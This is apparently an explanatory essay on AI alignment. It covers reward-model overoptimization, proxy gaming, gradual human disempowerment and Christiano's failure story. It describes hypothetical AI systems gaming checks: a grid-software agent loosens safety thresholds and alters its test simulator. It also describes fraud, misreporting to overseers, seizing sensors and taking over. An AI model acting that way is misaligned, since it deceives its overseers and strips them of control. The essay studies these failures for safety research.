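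R is the gain in gold score, and d measures how far the model's behaviour has moved from where it started. Specifically, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. α reflects how much the proxy helps at first, and β reflects how fast the benefit disappears. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. In the other formula, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the distance to the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

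Larger proxy models held up better. More surprisingly, a larger language model did not over-optimize more. Versions with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same distance. An optimizer's strength in this experiment depended on how hard it searched and little on its size. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, though, and thought none of their models could deliberately manipulate the proxy. They warned that their curves might not hold for models that can. The experiment also could not measure any difference between what human judges choose and what they really want, because the gold model was right by definition.

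*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits training methods that use no separate reward model, so removing the explicit proxy doesn't prevent overoptimization.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much extra data helps, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. If M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the divergence that developers allow, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, log M or K. It is like picking the best of a series of random draws, where each new draw is less likely to beat the best so far. Ignoring constants, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 40 per cent. The formula also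 suggests that developers should increase K only in step with log M.

In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, this curve explained at least 94 per cent of the variation in every setting. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, and slightly better in a few cases, so the curve's exact shape is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. Aouad and colleagues have yet to test the rule with human preferences or by training the language model itself.

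A slight error in what a proxy rewards can be enough to cause catastrophe instead of mere disappointment. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose proxy gives a small reward for reaching a stepping stone on the way to its real goal. Reaching the goal commits the agent to a long stay in an ordinary state with little reward, so it scores better on average by remaining at the stepping stone forever.

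In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reached a more general result about objectives that score a system on outcomes and ignore how it brings them about. A system that knows nothing about the world is useless but harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. A very capable system with an arbitrary objective would rearrange the world into something that hardly anyone wants. Marklund and colleagues calculated how much information about people's preferences the designer must put into an objective to keep the capable system from doing much worse than the useless one. Roughly, it is the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer must identify. The designer must identify many because most will turn out to be unattainable. For a coding agent, they imagined terabytes for each outcome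 and millions or billions of outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues give one example that closely resembles the complaint form. A coding agent maintains the software for a power grid and is rewarded for few outages and good results in simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. These changes put the grid at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch a failure like this once they know about it, but argue that nobody could list all the possible failures in advance.

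They also proved that a poor proxy can be useful to a limited system. However little information the designer provides, optimizing some proxy to some level is better than doing nothing. The weak security optimizer is a simple example.

The catastrophe result relies on the strong assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one is good reveals nothing about a similar one. Human preferences aren't like that. Marklund and colleagues relaxed the assumption by grouping outcomes into clusters of equal value, and argued that the required information would still be enormous, but they still treated the clusters as independent. If AI systems can learn general patterns in what people value and apply them in unfamiliar conditions, the amount of information required could be far smaller.

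### From one system to an economy

Organisations gamed their own figures long before AI. Since the 1990s the New York police have used CompStat, a management system in which senior officers question local commanders about crime in their precincts. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) cites it as a case where people tampered with the measurements and were eventually caught. A reported fall in crime can still be partly real, since a precinct can prevent some crimes and misrecord others, but the figures alone don't show how much of the fall is real.

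Clarke also explained why a police chief who understands the problem may not fix it. If the department stops trying to lower reported crime, its figures and the chief's career prospects will probably get worse. The security firm faces the same problem. If it switches all ten units from suppression to prevention, actual crime falls by 30 but reported crime rises by 10, so anyone who judges the firm by reported crime would think crime had risen.

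Other organisations then rely on the same reports. Suppose insurers set their premiums by reported crime, house buyers look at the premiums, and the national government judges the council by house prices. When the suppression of crime reports starts, premiums fall and house prices rise. Reported crime, premiums and house prices now all suggest that the district is safer, although all three depend on the same corrupted count.

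The insurers would normally be among the first to notice, because they pay for what the burglars take. Economies contain many such checks, in which somebody loses money when a number is false. But an insurer might also use an AI system to handle claims, and judge it by how little it pays out. If that system also learns to discourage claims, the insurer's losses fall along with the number of police reports, and the insurer no longer has a reason to question the drop in reports.

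If a council discovers all this and introduces an honest contract, reports will jump, premiums will rise and house prices will fall. A government that judges reforms by house prices will conclude that this one failed. Christiano expected repairs to proxies to go wrong in much this way. This can happen without any single system being very powerful, as long as each organisation checks its results against numbers that others are also optimizing.

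Repairs have had mixed results in language models, too. Models often learn that longer answers score better, and developers can correct for length. In the 2024 experiments on direct training methods, this correction did not reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse. Periodically retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback should work better. Gao and colleagues estimate that doing this k times adds an amount proportional to log k to the final gold score, so going from 10 rounds to 100 would add only as much as going from one to 10. The estimate assumes that the curve keeps the same shape in every round, which they had not tested.

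Clarke thought that tampering would be harder to catch in AI systems than in human institutions, which people can at least partly understand. Rohin Shah replied that machine learning systems are far easier to inspect than human beings, so an organisation that replaces its staff with them one by one might not become harder to understand. Another commenter pointed out that a newspaper editor can explain why a story is on the front page, but it is hard to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post. Shah agreed that a single system that replaced a whole institution would probably be harder to understand than the institution, and Clarke said he had meant that case.

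### Will measurement improve as well?

AI could also make proxies much better. A council with capable AI could compare every complaint with camera footage, hospital records and insurance claims. It wouldn't need to measure crime perfectly, only to detect enough suppression to bring the reward for suppression below the 2 points per unit that the firm earns from prevention. Strong optimization would then be an advantage, because the strong optimizer would put all ten units into prevention, and do so more effectively than the weak one.

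Gao and colleagues' results partly support this objection, since better proxy models reduced over-optimization while a larger language model didn't increase it. It is also plausible for many ordinary tasks, where somebody can check the result with reasonable effort.

But the council has to keep the reward below 2 for every harmful method the system can find, and it can only correct the methods it notices. The commenter who imagined the longer complaint form expected people to catch and patch such a system many times before it found a trick they couldn't see. Repeated patching also selects for hidden tricks, though, because it removes the visible ones. The outcome depends on whether the council gets better at detecting harmful methods faster than the system gets better at finding them.

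Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell made this condition precise. They considered a human who regularly replaces the proxy with one that counts the attributes most worth improving at that moment. They assumed that the robot wastes nothing, so it reduces an omitted attribute only when this helps a counted one. Under these conditions, every step leaves the human better off, as long as the robot changes the world slowly relative to how fast people react and doesn't interfere with their ability to change the proxy. A council that revises its contracts once a year may be quick enough for human firms but much too slow for AI systems that try thousands of tactics a week. Without the assumption about waste, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch the robot off immediately.

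AI could speed up the council as well, but as in Christiano's example of the voter, the results would come too late to show whether an AI adviser's advice was good. Unless scalable oversight (methods that let people judge AI work they could not evaluate unaided) provides a better signal, training will improve the adviser's persuasiveness faster than its judgement.

A council that doubts its measurements can also reduce the pressure on firms to improve them, as Aouad and colleagues' formula recommends when data is scarce. It could have investigators count crimes on a few randomly chosen streets, and base less of the firms' pay on reports whenever the two counts diverge. It would have to apply this rule to every firm at once.

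## How could people lose influence once their work is no longer needed?

A council can find out roughly how safe its residents are by sending investigators to count crimes on randomly chosen streets. Whether it acts on the result depends partly on how much it needs those residents. It now needs them a great deal, because they elect it, pay for it and fill most of its jobs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove most of these reasons to care about people. That could happen even if all the council's figures were accurate.

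Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, with many exceptions. People maintain this partly through explicit control, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The rest comes from what the researchers call implicit alignment. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so whoever runs them can't afford to let too many people become destitute or hostile. This dependence on people's participation gives them leverage they rarely have to use. It may matter more than explicit control, but it is easy to overlook because "we have never seen its absence". Even the worst governments of the past needed people to carry out their orders.

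### The economy, culture and the state

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and for over a century about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour. Most people can buy coffee because somebody pays them to work, and the coffee reaches them because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages too. If AI does the work instead, most income no longer goes to workers. Unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale, households have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what households want.

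Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. A calculator still needs someone to decide which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI eventually to make those decisions too, and they think ordinary competition is enough to make firms adopt it. A firm that keeps people in charge will be slower than one that doesn't. Employers also pay minimum wages and social contributions for people but not for software. And people who expect a machine to take their job have less reason to train for it, which makes them easier to replace.

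The result could be mild or severe. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are now, with income from shares or state payments, but they direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford some necessities, though entertainment may be almost free.

Kulveit and colleagues draw on evolutionary theory to describe culture as ideas and customs that compete to spread. Until now, these have needed people to carry them. A harmful ideology could do great damage, but the communities it ruined tended to lose out to others. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly consume culture, an idea could spread even if it had few human followers or did them no good.

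One small example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and all this text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies then behaved like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The persona did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it easily. Culture is the least certain part of the argument because, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, it also shapes what people want. That makes it hard to say when a culture has stopped serving people.

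States depend on people most visibly through taxes and force. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers became more responsive largely because they relied on their subjects for money and soldiers. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, and a government that badly mistreats the population they come from risks a coup. Automated police and drones have no such ties to the population. AI surveillance might even let a government stop a protest before it forms. Politicians might also rely on AI systems to draft legislation and explain existing law. Elections could continue while their results mattered less and less.

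### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the state and public opinion will correct an economy that stops serving people, because these systems can influence one another harmfully as easily as helpfully. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to shape both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. A company that profits from replacing workers can likewise lobby against limits on AI, earn more as a result and spend some of the extra money on more lobbying.

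A measure that helps people can also create a new weakness. Suppose most of the city's residents lose their jobs and the council supports them with an allowance from its taxes on AI companies. This solves the immediate problem, but residents now depend on a council that no longer depends on them for money. If they object to how it polices them, it can threaten to cut the allowance. Similarly, a state that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control over the state makes the state more vulnerable if AI systems have already learned to manipulate voters.

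These examples show only that a rescue can fail. The channels that had served tobacco companies were later used to run anti-smoking campaigns and pass advertising bans. Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that the incentives to replace people apply in all three systems at once, so none is likely to stay healthy long enough to repair the others.

### Measuring badly and not caring

Loss of participation dependence differs from the measurement gap, though both can leave people with institutions that don't serve them.

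| | Measurement gap | Lost participation dependence |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | Officials and AI systems pursue a number that no longer tracks what people want. | Those in charge no longer need people, so they have less reason to serve them. |
| What those in charge know | They may sincerely believe that things are improving. | They may know exactly how bad things are. |
| Effect of a better measure | It helps, at least until systems learn to game it. | It changes little by itself. |
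| A case without the other | New York police commanders who tampered with crime figures | Equatorial Guinea's oil-funded government |

New York's police had false numbers in the 1990s even though the city depended on human officers, taxpayers and voters. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small circle monopolises the oil money, and better statistics would not have given the government a reason to build clinics. Most people there remained extremely poor, and infant mortality fell only from 263 per thousand births in 1971 to 109 in 2010.

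The two problems can also make each other worse. Residents who are fed up with a misleading crime count can threaten to vote the council out, stop paying taxes or move away. As these threats weaken, the council has less reason to fix the count. A misleading number can also hide the loss of influence, since GDP may keep rising while people direct less and less of it.

### A state that no longer lives on wages

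Suppose a government collects 100 in revenue, 80 from taxes on wages and 20 from taxes on companies. Over two decades, AI takes over much of the work. Revenue doubles to 200, but only 40 of it comes from taxes on wages and 160 from taxes on companies. The share from wages has therefore fallen from 80 per cent to 20 per cent.

Before the change, if everyone refused to pay tax on their wages, the government would have 20 left and would have to negotiate. After the change, it would have 160 left, more than its entire earlier revenue. A general strike would also have shut down the companies before the change, but now most of them would keep running.

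The government also has less financial reason to invest in people. Suppose a school programme costs 5 and raises wages, and therefore wage tax revenue, by a tenth. It used to bring in 8 but now brings in 4, less than it costs. Spending 5 on power stations that raise company tax revenue by a tenth used to bring in 2 and now brings in 16. A finance minister who looked only at revenue would therefore switch from funding schools to building power stations.

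The falling share is only part of the explanation. It weakens citizens' bargaining power, which depends mostly on the share of revenue they can withhold, but the case for schools depends on how much extra tax an educated person pays. If total revenue had grown to 400, wages would still provide 80 and the schools would still pay for themselves, although the power stations would bring a higher return.

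Citizens in this state keep the vote, the courts and the right to protest. If the police are still human, officers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A state depends on its people for more than taxes, and a government could stop needing their taxes years before it could replace its army.

### The evidence from oil states

Some governments already get most of their revenue from sources other than their citizens' work, usually oil. Political scientists call them rentier states. In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) predicted that AI would put many more governments in this position. States and companies that earn their money from AI would lose the incentive to educate, employ or support ordinary people, because doing so would bring them no return.

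According to *The Intelligence Curse*, Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent of its revenue from oil, Norway about 30 per cent from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo about a third from mining. Norway and Congo rely on resources to a similar degree, with almost opposite results. Norway has saved over $300,000 per inhabitant in a public fund, while an estimated 73.5 per cent of Congolese lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and Drago and Laine consider this hard to copy.

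Even dictatorships differ in how well they provide for their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one ruler since the 1970s. Oman cut child mortality from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Research that Drago and Laine cite attributes generous welfare in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to rulers' fear of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people from an AI-funded dictatorship, because it could detect most plots early and put down uprisings with drones.

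Political scientists also dispute whether oil harms democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) objected that earlier studies mostly compared different countries over short periods, so something else about the oil countries could explain the results. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over longer periods, with some data going back to 1800. Growing reliance on resources was not associated with more authoritarian government, and in many of their tests it was associated with less.

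Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries moved to democracy at almost the same rate. After 1980, other countries did so more than twice as often as producers, or five times as often if producers are defined as countries with at least $500 of oil per person. Andersen and Ross attributed the change to the 1970s, when governments nationalised oil fields or renegotiated contracts and began to collect profits that had gone to foreign companies. Haber and Menaldo had argued against a resource curse on the grounds that most resource-rich states became more democratic, but Andersen and Ross objected that states without oil had made much more progress.

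In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, a review of the wider research, Ross (2013) found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, though he also listed weaknesses in that research. This evidence is mainly about dictatorships that fail to become democracies, and is less relevant to whether an established democracy would decay. Research cited in *The Intelligence Curse* found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

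Andersen and Ross found that oil made little difference until governments collected the profits, which matters for the comparison with AI. A country whose companies rent their AI systems from abroad might lose its wage taxes without gaining much else, which would leave its government poor rather than independent. Where governments do collect the money, Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil, because it doesn't run out and can also replace soldiers and officials, whom every oil state has still needed.

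### Slow decline and sudden collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguished two routes to an existential catastrophe. The decisive route is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by one superintelligent system escaping control. In the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from.

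Her example of the accumulative route is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has worn away trust in government. An AI-driven cyberattack, which a healthier society might have survived, then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people don't believe official information, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

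Kulveit and colleagues cite this work as related to theirs, but their scenario needs neither a trigger nor a collapse. Power stations and markets may run better than ever while people lose influence over them. Backup power, which would help in Kasirzadeh's scenario, would do almost nothing in theirs. The second half of Christiano's story is closer to Kasirzadeh's, since it also ends with a shock to a society that has become fragile.

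Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that harm can spread worldwide, but it is weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because most economies recovered.

### Would people let it happen?

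In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argued that both accounts describe feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out resistance, which would slow it down. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI.

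Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger labour protections than the United States, and China's government keeps tighter control over companies, so he thinks a single worldwide slide into powerlessness is unlikely. Within countries, people whose livelihoods depend on AI could form a political bloc against those who have lost work to it. Even the expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", that redirects AI development before such AI exists.

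The criticism is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss regulation, protest and redistribution, and explain why each might fail. On divergence, they answer that if some countries hold back to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence. Machine-breaking also did not stop looms from spreading, and Jedlička acknowledges that its direct effects were often short-lived.

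Jedlička's point about anticipation is harder to answer. The screenwriters could bargain because studios still needed their scripts. Resistance is most effective while institutions still depend on people's participation, so a public that sees the danger early could change course with tools that would be useless later. He does not show that this will happen in time. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly breaks out. By then, if Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments may be able to suppress it.

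### Ownership, votes and laws

Even if AI does all the work, people may still own the AI. Shareholders would receive the profits, and a public fund like Norway's could pay everyone a share. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this might keep people comfortable for some time, but don't think it would preserve their power. They cite the writer Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners also rely on courts and police to enforce their claims, and may let AI systems decide how to invest. And ownership helps only those who have it. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that later became part of *The Intelligence Curse*, warned that AI able to replace human labour would further entrench existing powers.

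Votes don't depend on work either. Pensioners pay little tax on wages, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. This is a real difficulty for the argument. But pensioners live among workers who expect the same treatment in old age, and the state still needs those workers' cooperation. No democracy has yet had an electorate whose work was hardly needed. Kulveit and colleagues expect such voters to keep their formal rights while the politicians they elect depend on AI systems to write and carry out policy.

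Laws can adapt as well, for instance by taxing AI profits or requiring human approval for important decisions. But the more such a law costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and countries without the law may outcompete those that have it. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, added that officials need expertise to challenge AI decisions and will lose it if they seldom use it. In his simulation, safeguards delayed an irreversible loss of human capacity but did not prevent it. The loss came after 25 to 35 years instead of 15 to 20. Those dates reflect the assumptions of a short workshop paper and are not a reliable forecast.

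Norway's experience suggests that the order of events matters more than any particular law. Norway had working courts, a free press and competitive elections before the oil money arrived. In the imaginary state, the government would have to listen if citizens demanded a guaranteed share of company taxes while taxes on their wages still provided 80 per cent of revenue. Once wage taxes provided only 20 per cent, citizens would have to rely on a promise the government had already made.

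## What is the case for calling it outer misalignment?

People could lose their leverage whatever the AI systems that replaced them were trying to do, but Christiano's case for calling the problem misalignment rests on the systems' aims. In 2021 he published a second story of failure, more detailed than the one from 2019. When a reader asked which parts of the story's automated economy were misaligned, he answered that every machine was.

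He did not offer the story as a forecast. In it, alignment is harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. That competence makes the story a useful test case, because carelessness explains little of the failure.

### A world that always looks good

The story opens with a boom in which AI systems run factories and shipping, choose investments, design military drones and help the Pentagon decide which ones to buy. Before long, people can't tell whether a factory design or an investment plan is any good, so they judge the systems by results. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano compared this to a breeder selecting an organism by how well it does, without looking at how it makes decisions.

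Some AI systems cheat. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory's system colludes with the auditors who value its output, and they produce an excellent quarterly report with no revenue behind it. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the reports from it still look fine.

People repair this by checking more and waiting longer before they score the systems. An adviser whose fraud comes to light the following year gets a heavy penalty, corrected accounts replace the false ones, and satellites watch the city. The repair works because it makes fraud score worse than honesty on average. Suppose an adviser's system earns 6 points for honest investing and 10 for a fraud that inflates the account, but loses 20 if anyone discovers the fraud before the scoring date. If the chance of discovery within a year is 10 per cent, fraud is worth 8 points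 on average and beats honesty. If people wait five years and the chance rises to 90 per cent, fraud is worth minus 8, and the system invests honestly. But if the system, still with the same goal, later gains enough control over the records to cut the chance to 5 per cent over any period, fraud is worth 9, and waiting longer no longer helps.

The repairs work for years. When drones become able to steal, kidnap and extort without anyone knowing who sent them, new rules and many new cameras make the attacks traceable, and they stop. No human understands how the rules work. People are healthier and happier by every measure they have. They could still shut the whole system down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant.

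They also have watchdog systems to warn them of danger. At first the warnings are useful and lead to real changes. Later, people can no longer tell a real warning from a bogus one. Ordinary auditing systems report no problem, while systems trained to be more sceptical always report one but say they can't demonstrate it in terms a human would follow.

Eventually, machines take control of the sensors. They plant weaknesses in some and destroy others, seize the data centres, and replace the training data with data that always shows good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. No report ever shows a problem, even though humanity is dead or powerless.

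In the talk, Christiano said the success of repairs of this kind depends on what a system learns when it receives a low score for bad behaviour. It might learn not to behave badly, or it might learn to avoid whatever people are likely to detect. Both lessons fit the same training data, and he did not know which one training would produce. He also didn't expect systems to cheat a little more each year until someone raised the alarm, because a system that understands that small frauds get caught would see them as mistakes. Punishing small frauds could teach it that bad behaviour works only on a very large scale.

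This limits how much comfort we can take from well-behaved systems. The later essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* judges most current language models to be pretty well aligned and counts reward hacking, in which a system earns its score by cheating, among the problems that are easy to detect. Its author is still very worried about future models. People in Christiano's story could have given a similarly favorable assessment of their own systems in the years after they stamped out the Ponzi schemes.

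### The argument

Christiano defended his diagnosis in the comments under the story. Set out in steps, his argument is roughly this:

1. Each machine takes actions that it can easily predict its operators would object to.
2. A machine that does this is not trying to do what its operators want, so it is misaligned.
3. The disaster happens because individual machines are trying to bring about the events that make it up.
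4. Therefore, changing what the individual machines are trying to do would prevent it.

The second step relies on intent alignment, which Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, defined by a system's motives, regardless of its knowledge or ability. An assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its employer prefers them to oranges is aligned. It would be misaligned if it knew she preferred oranges but bought apples because they earned it a better score.

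So it matters that the machines in the story can tell a measurement from the thing it measures. One commenter complained that such stories always need an AI too dumb to do this, and Christiano replied that his systems understand the difference perfectly well. Similarly, humans know that love, play and friendship are poor approximations to what evolution selected for, which is having many descendants, and they still prefer the approximations.

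The third step separates the story from a traffic jam, where every driver wants to get home, none wants the jam, and making one driver kinder or wiser would not clear the road. Christiano's machines each look for plans that people will judge good in hindsight, and together they succeed in producing a world that looks good in hindsight. The story has no machines that try to help people but fail because of how they interact.

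He applied the test to particular cases:

| System | What it does | What it can predict |
|---|---|---|
| Financial adviser | Puts the client's savings into a Ponzi scheme | The client will be unhappy on finding out a few months later. |
| Factory | Fabricates its earnings with the auditors' help | The owner will be unhappy when no revenue turns up. |
| Watchdogs | Frighten or reassure people according to what they asked for | People want to know whether they are really in danger. |
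| Sensor builders | Leave weaknesses for intruders who will keep the reports clean | Nobody who ordered the sensors wants the weaknesses. |

The adviser and the sensor builders are the clearest cases, because probably no operator would approve of either action if somebody explained it.

The watchdogs are harder to judge because in a sense they supply what people request, and the sceptical ones turn out to be right. But they would have given the same warning in a perfectly safe world, so the warning carries no information. Christiano thought an aligned watchdog would explain to people, as well as it could, how the sensors might fail and advise them on how to prevent it. That takes ability as well as good motives. If the danger is too complicated for any human to follow, people may struggle to tell an honest watchdog from a scaremonger.

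Another commenter asked why no inspecting system earns a large reward by exposing the others. Christiano answered that the plans don't look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every catch. They might involve machines that only other machines understand. He admitted that this was one way the story was gloomier than his own expectations, and the third step depends on it. If systems were rewarded for exposing the others, the pursuit of reward would lead some of them to work against the disaster.

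### What the word "outer" adds

Christiano put "outer" in brackets in the story's title, and he was not attached to the word. For him, outer alignment is the first step in certain approaches to building AI, where a developer designs a training objective that accurately reflects what people want and then optimizes for it to produce an aligned system. A developer using such an approach can ask whether the first step succeeded, but other approaches don't divide the work like this, and most AI systems aren't built this way. He therefore found it a bit weird to call a whole scenario, or a system at work in the world, "outer misaligned", and told readers who got nothing from the word to ignore it.

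He used it to flag an assumption about how systems generalize, meaning how they behave in situations unlike their training. In the story, each system keeps pursuing a natural extension of its training objective, but this need not happen. The 2018 essay warns against equating a system's motives with the objective that shaped it, and gives the example of evolution, which optimized humans for reproductive fitness without making them care about it.

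Christiano sketched two alternatives. A system might come to optimize the numbers recorded for its training, and then it would need to seize only the hardware it runs on, not every sensor in the world. Or it might acquire an unrelated goal and behave well until it had enough power to pursue it, as in the second half of his 2019 story. It could then leave the cameras alone, as long as nobody could take back the resources it controlled. He thought that in both versions failure would usually come earlier and adding sensors would do much less to prevent it.

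He thought the assumption of natural generalization was somewhat improbable and among the least realistic parts of the story. This considerably weakens the case for calling the problem "outer" but barely weakens the case for calling it "misalignment". As he pointed out, in every version people lose because individual systems are trying to make them lose. The four-step argument doesn't mention training objectives, so it could not show that the misalignment is outer even if every step were true.

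Calling the misalignment "outer" requires a claim about the objective. On one strict definition, an objective is outer-aligned if every model that performed optimally on it, after perfect training on unlimited data, would be intent-aligned. The objective in the story clearly fails this test, because a model that did as well as possible at getting people to judge its results good would take over the sensors. But many other objectives would fail just as clearly, including those of systems that never learn to do anything like this in practice.

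### When the operator wants profit

The first step of the argument assumes that the operators would object. But many operators are businesses, and a factory owner who plans to sell next month may welcome a false report. In that case the system is doing what its operator wants, and the buyer is the one harmed.

Christiano had an answer to part of this. The people who own and use AI systems want a messy range of things, such as happy lives, safety from violence, the respect of people they care about, and much the same for their children. They buy shares because they expect dividends that they can spend on things like houses and security services. They want a security service to keep them from getting shot, but they also want to feel safe, to be free of coercion, and to move around as they please. So profit is a proxy even for shareholders. A system as clever as those in the story would recognize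 that making an owner rich on paper, in a world where he controls nothing, does not give him what he wanted.

This is convincing where the harm reaches the operator, but much less so where it falls only on other people. It does reach the operator at the end of the 2021 story, when the owners are dead or powerless like everyone else. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, thought a likely route to bad outcomes was AI that gives some people what they want at the expense of distant or future resources that they don't own or care about. She found the usual categories of misuse, misalignment and accident less helpful in such scenarios.

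The city's security firm is such a case if its manager doesn't mind how complaints fall, because the system then serves him faithfully, and neither the residents nor the council operates it. We could count the council as the real operator, since it pays for the work. But then the firm has failed the council too, and retraining the software would leave the manager free to ask for the old version back. (Whether an economy of faithful systems like this one could still end badly was the subject of a dispute between Christiano and the researcher Andrew Critch.)

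### Systems too simple to know better

The first step also assumes that a machine can predict an objection. For example, a program that schedules the firm's patrols might be trained on crime reports. It sends cars where people call most, so districts where residents have given up calling get no patrols. The program does not model the council at all, so it cannot predict whether the council would object.

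Christiano's 2018 essay concedes that it may not be meaningful to ask whether a system of very low ability is aligned, such as an assistant that can't recognise or communicate with the person it works for. An economy could contain many such programs, setting insurance premiums or ranking job applicants, and if people lost influence to them, the first step of the argument would not hold.

There are two decent replies. The first is that programs this simple could not carry out the ending of the 2021 story, which requires machines that anticipate inspections and deceive the inspectors. This defends the 2021 story but not the slower kind of decline, since people can hand decisions to a simple program that deceives no one. The second is that stories about takeover by narrow systems were rare when Clarke and Martin compared scenarios in 2021, and they said they would welcome more of them.

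The better reply sets motives aside. The scheduler's developers wanted safe streets but trained it on phone calls, so its objective was wrong whether or not the scheduler could detect the error. If "outer misalignment" means a fault in the objective, the term fits the scheduler better than it fits the scheming machines of the 2021 story, even though the description "not trying to do what its operator wants" hardly fits the scheduler at all.

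### From a training step to an economy

When Critch asked whether "outer alignment failure" referred to the whole ecosystem of machines or to each machine separately, Christiano said he meant each machine. The term refers to one step in training, but it can then also describe an economy in which each machine has this failure.

Calling the problem outer misalignment requires explaining why so many separate systems would have the same fault. In the story, they share it because developers everywhere rely on the same kind of trial and error. The systems it produces are useful despite their faults, and nobody knows another method that is as useful.

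A commenter remarked that if one replaces "AI" with "complex financial product", Christiano's story reads much like the run-up to the 2008 financial crisis. The two are similar, but a mortgage bond has no aims, so any motives behind the 2008 crisis were people's. In Christiano's story, the people mostly behave sensibly, and the AI systems know what is wrong but don't tell anyone.

Christiano's own account of how a takeover would begin is a bigger problem for the third step. He said in the talk that one misbehaving system is generally not a problem, because others would oppose it or report it. Trying to take over makes sense for a system only if it expects the rest to join in. He compared this to a revolt or a coup, with one stable state in which everybody obeys because everybody else does, and another in which nobody does. A war or some other shock could move the world from one to the other.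 The same systems with the same aims could therefore produce either outcome, so their aims alone don't explain the disaster. But systems that didn't aim to take over would have nothing to coordinate on, so a shock wouldn't lead to a takeover. The conclusion still holds, at least for systems able to plan a takeover, but their aims are only part of the explanation, though a necessary one.

Christiano thought the people in the story had ways out other than changing the machines' aims. They could have foreseen the outcome and made agreements to avoid it, put more far-sighted decision-makers in charge of their institutions, or had a strong and competent world government. He also believed that AI creates or worsens many dangers besides misalignment. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10 to 20 per cent worse in expectation, and called this a minority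 of all the ways humanity might fall short of its potential.

If the disaster counts as misalignment because aligned systems would have prevented it, then it also counts as a coordination failure, because better coordination would have prevented it too. Rohin Shah, writing about this story and a similar one by Critch, thought that removing either the alignment failure or the coordination failure would make both stories implausible. He still guessed that, other things being equal, technical researchers would do slightly more good by working on alignment. One reason to agree is that a firm would lose nothing by switching to an aligned system that was just as useful, so such systems could spread without a treaty. An agreement not to use dangerous systems would have to hold for as long as they remained profitable.

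## What is the case for calling it a structural risk?

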